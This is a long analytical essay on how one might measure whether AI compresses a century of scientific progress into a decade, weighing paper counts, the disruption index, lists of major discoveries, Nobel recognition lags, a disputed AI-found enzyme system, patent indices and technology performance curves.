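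Between 1900 and 2010, the number of papers in physics and astronomy grew exponentially while this measure grew linearly. Biomedicine showed the same pattern from 1945. For science as a whole, the measure rose fastest just after the Second World War and again after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Its growth slowed from 2004, and it stagnated in some years up to 2020. By this measure, physics, astronomy and biology were still expanding, chemistry and engineering seemed to be stagnating, and medicine had contracted since around 2009. Amodei's claim covers both biology and medicine, which were moving in opposite directions.

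The straight line doesn't confirm Rescher's law, because the score measures variety within a sample of fixed size. A sample of 10,000 phrases can never contain more than 10,000 different ones, so the score could not have grown exponentially for long even if the total number of scientific concepts had. The score also doesn't measure depth. If thousands of medical researchers concentrate on one promising class of drugs, their titles will repeat each other and the score will fall, even though patients may benefit greatly. Milojević accepts that concentration can solve existing problems faster, but suspects that it slows later progress by producing fewer new ideas.

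### Crowded fields

Publishing more papers could also make good ones harder to notice. Johan Chu and James Evans tested this in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared citation patterns within each subject as it grew. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of its papers received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the least-cited half's share had fallen from 43.7% to just over 20%.

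In large fields, the most-cited papers also tended to stay the same from year to year. Chu and Evans think that when readers and reviewers have too many papers to keep up with, they understand a new one by relating it to work they already know, so new ideas get little attention. If that is right, a tenfold increase in papers might slow the replacement of old ideas.

The evidence is only correlational, though, and a field's citations can concentrate for other reasons, such as a few methods becoming standard. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) adds a simulation in which very fast growth of the literature causes stagnation with everything else held fixed. But in its data, the share of papers that nobody cites within two years has been falling in every discipline, which complicates the idea that papers are being overlooked.

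The economics blog Noahpinion argues that AI systems can read the whole literature and combine results from distant fields, which overloaded human readers can't do. If the bottleneck in large fields is human attention, AI might remove it. But scientists would have to trust AI's judgement about which unknown papers deserve attention, and an AI that ranks papers by citations would reinforce the problem.

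### The disruption index

The best-known evidence that the average paper now matters less is *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, 2023). It uses an index that runs from −1 for the most consolidating papers to 1 for the most disruptive. The idea is that a disruptive paper makes earlier work obsolete, so later scientists cite it without citing the papers it built on, whereas they cite a consolidating paper together with its predecessors.

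To compute the index for one paper, we collect every paper from the next five years that cites it or cites anything in its reference list. We then sort them into three groups:

- *a* papers cite the original paper but none of its references
- *b* papers cite both
- *c* papers cite only its references

The index is (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *c*). If ten later papers cite only the original, five cite both the original and its references, and five cite only its references, the index is (10 − 5) ÷ 20 = 0.25.

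Park, Leahey and Funk calculated this for about 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010, and checked the pattern in other databases. The average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 for papers in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero for papers in the physical sciences.

Vincent Holst and four co-authors replied in 2024 with *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science*. Their objection concerns papers for which the database records no references at all. With no references, *b* and *c* must both be zero, so the index is 1, the maximum, as soon as anyone cites the paper. Most of these papers do have references in the original document, and the database has simply failed to capture them. Such gaps are more common for older papers. Suppose that 40% of the papers from an early year have missing reference lists, that 5% do in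 a later year, and that all the others score zero. The average falls from 0.40 to 0.05 although nothing about science has changed. (These numbers are invented.)

Holst and his co-authors also found that a plotting error had left papers without references out of the published charts of the distribution, though not out of the averages. They concluded that the reported decline occurred because such papers became rarer over time. When they shuffled the citations at random but kept those papers, they got a similar decline.

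Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a decline remains when they remove the papers without references, even with their critics' preferred data and method. They said their critics' regression shows a decline too. They also objected to the critics' choice of database, which contains nearly three times as many papers without references as the one Park, Leahey and Funk used, partly because it includes types of document with poor records.

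I think the critics have shown that the fall of more than 90% was a large overstatement, but there is a reasonable case that some decline remains. With millions of papers, even a tiny decline will be statistically significant, so significance doesn't settle much. The compression claim depends on the size of the decline, which is still in dispute.

We could infer little about the total from even a genuine fall in the average. Park, Leahey and Funk reported that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant over the decades while the literature grew enormously. Rescher described the same pattern, which fits a steady flow of important findings among a growing number of minor ones. But this result comes from the same index, so missing reference lists may distort it too.

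The index also depends on citation habits. Reference lists have become longer, so a later paper is more likely to cite both a discovery and its predecessors, which lowers the index. An AI system that writes papers and cites everything relevant would lower it further, whatever it had discovered.

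## Could we count major discoveries?

We could count only the major discoveries instead of every paper, as Amodei does when he argues for a tenfold speed-up in biology. They are few enough that one person could list them all, but getting people to agree on the list is much harder and often takes decades.

### Amodei's count

Amodei estimates that researchers make perhaps one major discovery a year in biology, and thinks these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. Most of them are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include CRISPR, which lets researchers edit genes; genome sequencing; optogenetics, which makes a neuron fire when light shines on it; mRNA vaccines; and CAR-T, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack a disease. He also lists a few insights, such as the germ theory of disease.

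At one a year, biologists make about ten such discoveries in an ordinary decade. Ten times that rate would be about a hundred, or one every five weeks. If major discoveries arrive at random and average one a year, the chance of ten or more in a single year is about one in nine million, so one year at the tenfold rate would convince anyone who accepted the count.

Amodei's essay contains more than one count, though. Right after giving the rate of one a year, he credits "a few discoveries per decade" with most of our basic understanding of biology and many of the most powerful treatments. Later he suggests picturing a century of progress as "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts", or 60 discoveries of two different sizes. So a century of biology could be about 100 discoveries, or 60, or perhaps 30-40. If biologists made 35 in a decade with powerful AI, the compression factor would be about 10 on the smallest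 count and 3.5 on the largest. Amodei offers these figures as guesses, but anyone testing the claim would need to choose one in advance.

The count also leaves out the rest of biology's progress, which he estimates could be almost half of the total. He thinks the rest mostly follows from the major discoveries, but it may follow slowly. If half of progress went ten times as fast and the other half kept its present pace, biology as a whole would move 5.5 times as fast.

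### Historians' lists

Historians have compiled long chronologies of science and technology that we could use to estimate a baseline rate. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, took Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans's list of 8,583 important events, kept the 7,198 that came after the Dark Ages, and divided the number in each year by the world's population. This rate peaked in 1873 and fell throughout the twentieth century. Huebner fitted a bell-shaped curve to the data and concluded that humanity was about 85% of the way to an economic limit on technology. He acknowledged that the limit might instead be the human brain, and that inventions such as artificial intelligence could raise the rate again.

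Most of this decline comes from dividing by population. Huebner's fitted curve, with his own population figures, gives about 15.7 events a year per billion people in 1900 and 5.9 in 2000, a fall of 62%. Without the division, the same curve gives about 26 events in 1900 and 36 in 2000, a rise of around 40%.

Dividing by population made sense for Huebner, who wanted to know how innovative the average person is. But the compression claim is about the world's total progress in a century, however many people it took, so the undivided count is the right one. Even for Huebner's purpose, the world's population is a poor measure of how many people might invent something. He notes that many people live in poor countries that contribute little to new technology. In his review, *Discussion of Huebner Article*, Modis (2005) takes up the related point that innovators are a shrinking share of humanity.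 If so, the rate per head can fall even though each innovator achieves as much as before.

Other critics attacked the list itself. John Smart, who ran a foundation devoted to the idea that technology is accelerating, argued that much progress goes unseen because it happens inside existing products. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) reports his example that the car may be one major innovation, but a Model T and a Toyota Prius use very different technologies. *A dark age of Innovation?* (Nova, 2005) reports that Theodore Modis agreed with Huebner that exponential growth could not last, but expected a long, slow decline that mirrors the earlier climb.

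Charles Murray, a political scientist, scored people and events for his book *Human Accomplishment* (2003) by how much space standard reference works gave them. He stopped at 1950 because opinions about later work had not had time to settle. Michael Woodley calculated in 2012 that Huebner's series and Murray's numbers have a correlation of 0.865, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* This makes it less likely that Huebner's trend is a quirk of one pair of compilers. But people who write chronologies and encyclopaedias read each other's work, so they may share blind spots. The correlation also doesn't depend on the level of the count, and would still be 0.865 if Murray had listed ten times as many events in every period.

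The level matters because each list has its own threshold for importance. Bunch and Hellemans count roughly 36 events a year for all of science and technology around 2000, while Amodei counts about one a year for biology alone. As Rescher argued, findings that meet a stricter standard accumulate more slowly, so we can't apply the long list's growth rate to the short one.

### Asking scientists to rank discoveries

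In 2018 Patrick Collison, a founder of Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen tried to avoid relying on historians' judgement by asking scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields. They used the answers to estimate how the quality of these discoveries had changed from decade to decade. They described the results in an essay for The Atlantic, which Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018) quotes. The blog Nanopolitan (2018) reproduces a sample question, which asks a physicist whether the discovery of the neutron or another discovery contributed more to scientific understanding.

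Schwichtenberg recounts in *Is scientific progress slowing down* that physicists judged discoveries in their field to have become less important. Collison and Nielsen concluded that progress across the sciences was barely keeping pace with the past, even though scientists were spending far more time and money.

Comparing pairs of discoveries spares us from deciding how many there were, but for the same reason it can't give us a compression factor. If physicists preferred discoveries from the 1920s to those from the 1980s in 70% of comparisons, we would learn which decade they think was better, but not whether the 1920s were worth 1.2 or 12 times as much as the 1980s.

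Counting Nobel prizes also can't reveal a large increase in the number of discoveries, since a single year's prize in a field can honour at most two. If biologists made a hundred major discoveries in a decade, the prize in physiology or medicine would need at least fifty years to honour them all. The committee would have more to choose from, so the prizewinning discoveries might be better, but we couldn't convert that improvement into years of progress.

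The comparisons may also favour older work, because today's physicists learned about the neutron from textbooks and other scientists have had ninety years to build on it. Collison and Nielsen stopped at the end of the 1980s because committees had so far honoured only three discoveries made since 1990, too few to judge. The magazine UnHerd, which gives that figure for physics, suggests that committees may be waiting longer to see which discoveries turn out to matter, or that progress may be slowing.

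### Splitting and lumping

The count also depends on where one discovery ends and the next begins. Bunch and Hellemans list 37 events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner concedes that some people would call this double counting, since only the first flight demonstrated a new technology. He says removing minor improvements would make the recent decline steeper, because a larger share of recent entries are improvements.

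Amodei errs in the other direction. He treats "various kinds of microscopy" as one example, although the electron microscope dates from the 1930s and the atomic force microscope from the 1980s. He also mentions constant improvements to CRISPR since its invention without listing them separately. But in a footnote brainstorming discoveries that AI might make, he includes "more efficient and selective CRISPR" and "more advanced cell therapies". By the standard he uses for the past, these would count as part of CRISPR and CAR-T.

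If we count past improvements as part of the discoveries they improved but count future improvements separately, we get a compression factor above 1 even when nothing has sped up. Suppose biologists make ten major discoveries in the decade before powerful AI and ten in the decade after it, each with three important improvements. Counting ten for the earlier decade and forty for the later one gives a factor of 4. AI companies would have an incentive to count this way, and might do so without noticing, because a new improvement often looks like a breakthrough. We could reduce the problem by putting discoveries from both decades in a single list and having the same panel decide which entries to merge.

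### The recognition lag

Anyone who compiles a list of major discoveries has to judge recent work with less information than older work. The recognition lag is the time between a discovery and general agreement that it was important. We can measure one version of it by comparing the year in which scientists published a discovery with the year in which they won a Nobel prize for it. Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *The Nobel Prize delay*, did this for physics, chemistry and medicine:

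| Share of prizes | Physics | Chemistry | Physiology or medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years of the discovery, before 1940 | 61% | 48% | 45% |
| Within 10 years of the discovery, after 1985 | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| More than 20 years after the discovery, before 1940 | 11% | 15% | 24% |
| More than 20 years after the discovery, after 1985 | 60% | 52% | 49% |

Others have found the same trend. In *Science is getting harder*, Clancy found that before the 1970s, about 90% of the papers behind each year's prizes were less than twenty years old at the time of the award. By 2015, the share was closer to half. *Interdisciplinarity* (2018) puts the typical delay at around 20 years. An older count for physics, cited in *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* (2008), gave an average of about 12 years.

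Becattini and colleagues suspect that the delay has grown because breakthroughs in fundamental science have become rarer, so committees have to look further back to find worthy winners. They doubt the opposite explanation, that important discoveries now outnumber prizes and a queue has formed, because some recent discoveries, such as graphene, won prizes quickly. They also argue that if breakthroughs were still as common, we would have seen more advances on the scale of relativity. This argument is weak, because it assumes that we can already tell which recent discoveries are on that scale.

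Scientists often know that a discovery is important long before it wins a Nobel Prize, so the prizes exaggerate how long recognition takes. Citations might give a better estimate. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) searched 22 million papers for "sleeping beauties", which attract little notice for years and then suddenly receive many citations.

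To score a paper, they draw a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year. For each year up to the peak, they subtract the actual number of citations from the line's value and divide the result by the actual number, or by 1 if there were none. They then add up these values for all the years. If a paper gets no citations until ten years after publication and then peaks at 20, the line rises by 2 a year, and the score is 2 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 90. If its citations instead rise by 2 a year to 20, the score is 0. A score of 90 would put a paper well within the top 1%.

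Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between normal papers and "sleeping beauties", which are recognized long after publication. Citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what statisticians now call principal component analysis took off in 2002. Citations to a 1958 method for preparing graphite oxide took off in 2007, and those to the 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete took off in 1994. Among the thousand papers with the highest scores for delayed recognition, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from other fields.

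Citations can lag behind a discovery's recognition. Statisticians used Pearson's method for decades before 2002, so the burst of citations mostly shows that people in other fields had begun to use it. But some work is neglected even in its own field. Biologists took about three decades to accept Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, as *Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* (2019) recounts. The usual explanations for such cases are a conservative community, errors of judgement and a discipline that is not yet ready.

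Early citations seem to be least reliable for unusual work. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan, in *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), measured a paper's novelty by whether it cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited 1% in the long run, but not in the first few years. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals. Using early citations to identify major discoveries will therefore miss some of the most original ones.

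AlphaFold was recognised very quickly. In 2021 Google DeepMind published the version that largely solved protein structure prediction, and two of its creators shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. Biologists had been working on the problem for fifty years, and a regular competition tested each team's predictions against structures that laboratories had determined but not yet released. When AlphaFold succeeded, they already knew what the problem was and why it mattered. With CRISPR, neither was clear in advance. Scientists had known about the unusual repeats in bacterial DNA since the 1980s, but according to Amodei it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that CRISPR could edit genes. So the list will fill up quickly if AI mostly answers famous questions, but it could stay short for a long time if AI mostly finds things that nobody was looking for, as CRISPR's discoverers did.

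### A tenfold decade on its last day

To estimate how much difference the lag makes, suppose that half of all major discoveries are generally recognised within 20 years, and that an unrecognised discovery has the same chance of recognition every year. That chance is about 3.4%, since 0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.5. After *t* years, the recognised share is 1 − 2^(−*t*/20).

On the last day of a decade, its discoveries are between zero and ten years old. If they arrived evenly, the average recognised share is

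1 − (1 − 2^(−1/2)) ÷ (½ ln 2) ≈ 0.155.

So scientists have recognised only about 15% of the decade's major discoveries by the time it ends. An ordinary decade in biology contains ten, by Amodei's count, and a tenfold decade contains a hundred, of which about 15 have won recognition. That is only 1.5 times what people will eventually credit to the ordinary decade, and the gap closes slowly:

| Years since the decade ended | Recognised discoveries, out of 100 | Compared with the final 10 of an ordinary decade |
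|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 40 | 4 times |
| 20 | 58 | 5.8 times |
| 40 | 79 | 7.9 times |

A fairer comparison is with an ordinary decade on *its* last day, when scientists had recognised about 1.5 of its ten discoveries. The ratio is then 10, as it should be. But 1.5 is an average, and about one ordinary decade in five would have no recognised discoveries on its last day, so we would have to pool several past decades to get a stable baseline. We would also have to use lists written at the end of each decade, because today's histories include discoveries from the 1980s that nobody appreciated in 1990.

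Assuming a constant yearly chance of recognition is crude, because the chance may shrink for discoveries that nobody has noticed at all. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) reports that a deeply neglected paper's probability of being noticed falls rapidly the longer it has been neglected. If the median stayed at 20 years, more discoveries would then be recognized early on, and the share recognized by the last day would be higher than 15%.

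The formula implies that 29% of discoveries win recognition within ten years, but the Nobel figures suggest a lower share. Becattini and colleagues found that only 9-18% of prizes since 1985 came that fast. If recognition climbed evenly to 15% after ten years, scientists would have recognised only seven or eight of the hundred discoveries by the last day of the decade. That is fewer than they eventually recognise from an ordinary decade, so tenfold progress could look like a slowdown.

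AI could shorten or lengthen the lag between a discovery and its recognition. AI systems might test new findings quickly and point out the important ones, but experts who face ten times as many candidates may take longer to get to each. Some discoveries also will not look important until people use them, so the lag for those will include the delay between discovery and use.

### The disputed enzyme system

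On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced what could be a discovery of the kind Amodei counts. Anthropic said its AI agents found the system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, biologists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase. The pattern resembled the one that first drew attention to CRISPR.

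Nobody yet knows what the system does. Amodei wrote that Anthropic suspects it "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary, and pointed out that they don't demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, found the work "genuinely intriguing". At the time of the dispute, the work had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

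If we had to decide now, we would probably leave Anthropic's find off a list of major discoveries, although a panel applying the same standard in 1990 would have left out CRISPR too. Anthropic makes a similar point by comparing its find with CRISPR, the enzymes that made genetic engineering possible, and the heat-resistant enzyme from a Yellowstone hot spring that laboratories now use to copy DNA, all of which began as oddities in microbes. But biologists must also have noticed many oddities that led nowhere, and nobody compiles lists of those, so we don't know what fraction lead to major discoveries.

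The date is also disputed. Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told reporters that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) and The Insider's Russian-language *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* report his account. Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript to Claude, and worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations,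 and that its molecular biology team has no access to them.

Whether Claude learned from Mestre's drafts matters a great deal for credit but less for a count of discoveries, which should include the enzyme system once, whoever found it. But the count needs a date for each discovery. If we date a discovery by when somebody first makes it, and Mestre is right, this one dates from between 2022 and 2025. If we date it by when it becomes public, as Dellsén's later account of progress suggests, it dates from September 2026.

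The discovery is also hard to compare with Amodei's baseline, the work of unaided human biologists. If Mestre was about to publish, Anthropic's agents brought it forward by months at most, and it should count almost entirely towards the baseline. But Mestre had worked with Claude constantly for three years, so his research was not unaided either. To decide how much of the discovery counts towards the baseline, we would have to estimate when he would have made it without AI, which we cannot learn from any record.

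A panel could get around some of these problems by giving each new claim a probability instead of a yes or no. If it gave a find like this a 5% chance of becoming a major discovery, 200 such finds would count as ten major discoveries, an ordinary decade's worth by Amodei's estimate. The probabilities would have to come from the track record of similar finds by human biologists, who usually pursue an oddity only when they have some reason to think it promising. Agents that can sift 3,500 candidates in a day may turn up many more oddities with a much lower success rate. We would need perhaps twenty years of results from AI-led searches to know that rate.

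## Could we count patents?

Lists of major discoveries depend on the judgement of whoever compiles them. With patents, a government office has already judged, dated and published every entry, and the American records run almost unbroken from 1836.

### What a patent certifies

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making or using a specific new device or process for a fixed number of years. In exchange, the inventor must publish a description of it. An examiner checks that the invention is new and could be useful. In *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, the classic survey of the subject, Griliches (1990) thinks this standard is not very high, and probably about as demanding as the one journals apply to articles.

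A patent shows that somebody had a new idea and expected it to be worth the cost of filing. Most of these ideas turn out to be worth little. In a 1957 survey of American patent owners, the average gain from patents that were in use and had made money was $577,000, but the median was only about $25,000. Later studies of European patents, which lapse unless the owner pays a regular fee, suggest that 5-10% of patents account for half the total value of patent rights.

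### Why raw counts mislead

US patent grants peaked around 1970 and fell through the decade, which some people took as a sign that inventors were running out of ideas. Griliches showed that applications had barely declined, and he called the fall in grants a "bureaucratic mirage". The Patent Office had lost staff, and in 1979 it had no budget to print the patents it had approved. Over the long run, grants rose and fell roughly in proportion to the number of examiners.

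Counting applications avoids this problem, but the incentive to apply also changes. Applications by US residents peaked in the late 1920s and were still below that level sixty years later, even though inventors had since produced the microchip and the contraceptive pill. One reason is that American courts became more hostile to corporate patents in the late 1930s. Companies in newer industries also relied more on secrecy and on being first to market, and rising wages made the patent system more expensive to use. If people stopped filing for minor ideas, the average patent became more important while the total stayed flat.

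Industries also differ in how many patents they obtain for the same research spending. Car and aircraft makers take out far fewer than would be expected from their research budgets. Drug companies obtain fewer per dollar of research than paper companies, even though they rate patents as better protection. A shift of research from one industry to another can therefore change the total number of patents by itself.

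To test Amodei's claim about biology, we would have to sort patents into fields, which creates further errors. The Patent Office once reported rapid growth in Japanese aircraft patents, although Japan barely had an aircraft industry. Its staff had counted every engine patent under both cars and aircraft, and nearly all the Japanese engine patents were for cars.

Some companies file patents mainly to block competitors or to have something to trade in a lawsuit, and AI that drafts applications cheaply would make this easier. Other inventions are never submitted to a patent office. Griliches thought it unlikely that patented inventions made up more than half of the advances in knowledge that raise productivity.

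Patents are much better for comparing companies than for comparing periods, and the compression claim compares periods. Differences in research spending account for about 90% of the variation in patent numbers between firms, but only about 30% of the variation within a firm from year to year.

### Weighting by citations

We can give important patents more weight by counting how often later patents cite them. Bronwyn Hall, Adam Jaffe and Manuel Trajtenberg made an influential case for this in 2005. *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of this method for comparison. It divides a patent's citations by the average for patents granted in the same year, because older patents have had longer to collect citations, then adds 1 so that an uncited patent still counts. A patent with 12 citations, from a year in which the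 average is 4, gets a weight of 1 + 12/4 = 4.

Citations carry information about a patent's value. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg found that companies whose patents averaged one more citation each had stock market values about 3% higher. In a study of CT scanners described by Griliches, Trajtenberg found that citation-weighted patent counts tracked the benefits to users, while plain counts tracked manufacturers' research spending.

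But this weighting doesn't help with the compression claim. Since we divide by each year's average, the average weight is 2 in every year, so a year's total is always twice its number of patents. A decade of brilliant patents gets the same score as a decade with the same number of trivial ones.

We could instead count each patent's citations over its first ten years and skip the division. The results would then depend on citation habits, which have changed a lot. The Patent Office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent got its first recorded citation in 1956 and had ten by 2018. A 2002 patent on a "method of swinging on a swing", issued to a five-year-old, had eleven, many of them added by examiners.

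### Weighting by the stock market's reaction

Kogan and colleagues estimate what a patent is worth from the owner's share price, using 1.8 million patents that listed US companies received between 1926 and 2010. The Patent Office issues patents on Tuesdays, and the method has four steps:

1. Take the company's share return from Tuesday to Thursday and subtract the return of the whole market.
2. Estimate how much of the remainder is due to the patent. Share prices are slightly more volatile in the days after a grant, and from the size of this difference Kogan and colleagues conclude that the patent accounts for only about 1.5% of the variance. They also assume that a patent can't have a negative value.
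3. Multiply the result by the company's market value, and divide by the number of patents it received that day.
4. Divide by 0.44. Investors already expected a typical application to succeed with a probability of about 56%, so the price moves by only the remaining 44% of the patent's value.

If a company worth $1 billion receives one patent, and step 2 attributes a 0.3% return to it, the estimate is $3 million ÷ 0.44, or about $6.8 million. The median estimate for all the patents is $3.2 million in 1982 dollars, which Kogan and colleagues concede may be too high.

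The method can separate a patent's commercial value from its technical influence. A 2001 IBM patent on reserving a place in the queue for an aeroplane toilet has 21 citations, placing it in the top fifth for its year. IBM's share price did not rise when the company received the patent, and IBM later let it lapse. By contrast, Amazon's shares rose 34% in the two days after it patented recommendations based on shopping carts.

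The yearly totals peak in the 1920s, the 1960s and the 1990s. The index leaves out universities, governments and private companies, and it measures profit, some of which comes at the expense of competitors. Because the patents a company receives on one day share a single estimate, a company that already gets patents every Tuesday can't raise its total just by getting more. This guards against padding, but the index would also miss a real tenfold increase in the company's inventions unless its shares moved more on those days. Each estimate is also proportional to the company's market value, so a boom in AI shares would inflate the index unless we corrected for it.

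### Weighting by text

In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020) use only the wording of patents, which lets them compare more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010. They consider a patent important if it differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones.

They start by weighting each word in a patent by how rare it was in *earlier* patents. "Alternating current" was almost unheard of when Nikola Tesla used it in an 1888 motor patent, so it gets a high weight there, although thousands of later patents contain it. They then score the similarity of every pair of patents from 0, for no words in common, to 1, for the same words in the same proportions. A patent's importance is

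importance = total similarity to patents filed in the next 10 years ÷ total similarity to patents filed in the previous 5 years.

Suppose one patent scores 50 for similarity to past patents and 200 for similarity to future ones, while another scores 200 and 400. (These numbers are invented.) Importance is the future score divided by the past score, so the first patent's is 4 and the second's is 2. The second is less important, even though it resembles future patents more, because it was already part of an established technology.

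Finally, to remove the effect of changes in language, they subtract the average importance of each year's patents from the importance of each patent that year. They call the top 10% of patents over the whole period breakthroughs. Their index is the number of breakthroughs per year divided by the US population.

To check the method, they collected about 250 historically important patents. On average, the method ranked these above 74% of all patents, while citations ranked them above only 54%. When both measures are adjusted for the year, the figures are 78% for the method and 75% for citations. Some famous inventions rank low, with Morse code and pasteurisation in the bottom fifth.

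The index shows three waves. The first, from 1870 to 1880, included the telephone, electric lighting and better railways. The second, from 1920 to 1935, came largely from chemicals and plastics. The third began in 1985 and was still going when the data ended. It came largely from computing, genetics and telecommunications.

Higher values of the index were also followed by faster productivity growth over the next ten years. After 1948, a rise of one standard deviation was followed by TFP growth about 0.5 percentage points a year faster. For 1889-1957, when only output per hour is available, the difference was 1.5-2 points a year. The economist Jacob Schmookler had found little correlation between *total* patent numbers and TFP in the early 1950s, so the weighting seems to add information. The evidence is only correlational, though, and the latest wave fits the pattern poorly. According to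 Poets&Quants (2019), Kelly and colleagues accept that productivity growth has slowed but think the current wave is comparable to earlier ones.

Part of the third wave may just reflect more patenting, since patents per head also rose sharply after 1980. If the Patent Office granted ten times as many patents with the same mix of quality, the index would rise roughly tenfold. Subtracting each year's average causes the opposite problem, because it would remove most of the improvement if every patent in a year became twice as important.

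### Two exceptional decades

Suppose we could identify breakthroughs by a fixed standard, and compare an ordinary decade with two possible AI decades:

| Invented decade | Patents | Breakthroughs | Compression factor, all patents | Compression factor, breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Many more filings | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Better inventions | 9,000 | 3,000 | 0.9 | 3 |

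The raw count shows a century of progress in the second decade and a mild slump in the third, while the count of breakthroughs shows an ordinary second decade and an exceptional third. The citation weights described above would give the same result as the raw count in every row, since they only double it.

### How long we would have to wait

At the typical speed Griliches assumes, the Patent Office issues nearly all eventual grants within four years of filing. But in the late 1960s half of grants took more than three years, and a surge in applications could bring such delays back. The share-price method needs only three more days, but the citation and text measures use ten-year windows, so they need ten more years of patents to be filed and then granted.

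| Measure | When we could read it for a decade ending in 2039 |
|---|---|
| Number of grants | About 2043 |
| Share-price reaction | About 2043 |
| Citations over ten years | About 2053 |
| Text, ten years forward | About 2053 |

A shorter window would give an earlier but rougher answer. Kelly and colleagues found that text scores from the first year after filing help predict later citations, even after accounting for the citations a patent has already received. With a one-year window, we could have a provisional text index by about 2044.

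### A century of patents

US patents carry serial numbers, and the records that Kelly and colleagues used run from number 3,930,271 at the start of 1976 to number 9,113,586 in 2015, so the total number issued grew about 2.1% a year. A century of patents would roughly triple that total on the constant-amount reading (1 + 100 × 0.021 = 3.1) and multiply it by eight on the constant-growth reading (1.021¹⁰⁰). An eightfold increase in a decade would take growth of 23% a year.

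If AI immediately raised the number of patents issued each year tenfold and kept it there for ten years, that would count as a century on the constant-amount reading but only about 54 years on the constant-growth reading. To reach the eightfold increase in ten years with steady output, the Patent Office would have to issue about 33 times as many patents a year as it does now.

The waves make it harder to choose a baseline for breakthroughs. Kelly and colleagues' index was still in a wave in 2010, so a baseline from the years just before then would assume a hundred-year boom, which no century has had. An average over 1840-2010 would include the long quiet periods between waves, making the claim easier to satisfy.

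### Invention and basic science

Even a perfect patent index would measure invention rather than science as a whole. Patents cover useful devices and processes, so neither the discovery of the neutron nor the proof of a theorem could be patented. Schmookler, who worked with patent counts for years, did not think they measured the search for new knowledge.

Basic research influences patents indirectly. Griliches found some evidence that US residents filed more patent applications when universities spent more on basic research, though he considered the result tentative. The connection is closer in biology, because many of the discoveries Amodei has in mind are tools, which inventors can patent. Patents on recombinant DNA and on PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, are among Kelly and colleagues' top 1%. Patents could therefore provide some evidence about Amodei's claim, but almost none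 about the abstract fields that MacAskill and Moorhouse also count.

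## Could we use the performance of technologies?

A performance curve records what a technology can do, or what it costs, per unit over time. It shows how well an invention works, while a patent shows only that the invention is new. Performance curves are also harder to pad than counts of papers or patents, because adding trivial inventions doesn't change the curve. Many of them go back decades, which gives us a baseline rate of progress.

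### Four curves

Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Leading AI chips from 2024 have about 100 billion on each piece of silicon. That is about 25 doublings in 53 years, close to the doubling every two years that Gordon Moore predicted.

Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001, about $1,200 in late 2015 and about $500 in 2022. The cost fell by roughly 55% a year from 2001 to 2015, but by only 12% a year from 2015 to 2022.

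According to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), solar modules cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. From 1980 to 2013, the price fell by about 10% a year.

American farmers harvested about 42 bushels of corn per acre in 1955 and about 179 in 2024. Yields have risen by a roughly steady two bushels a year, so the constant-amount reading fits them better than the constant-growth reading. On the constant-amount reading, a century of progress would add another 200 bushels per acre, roughly doubling the yield. On the constant-growth reading, at the present 1.1% a year, the yield would triple.

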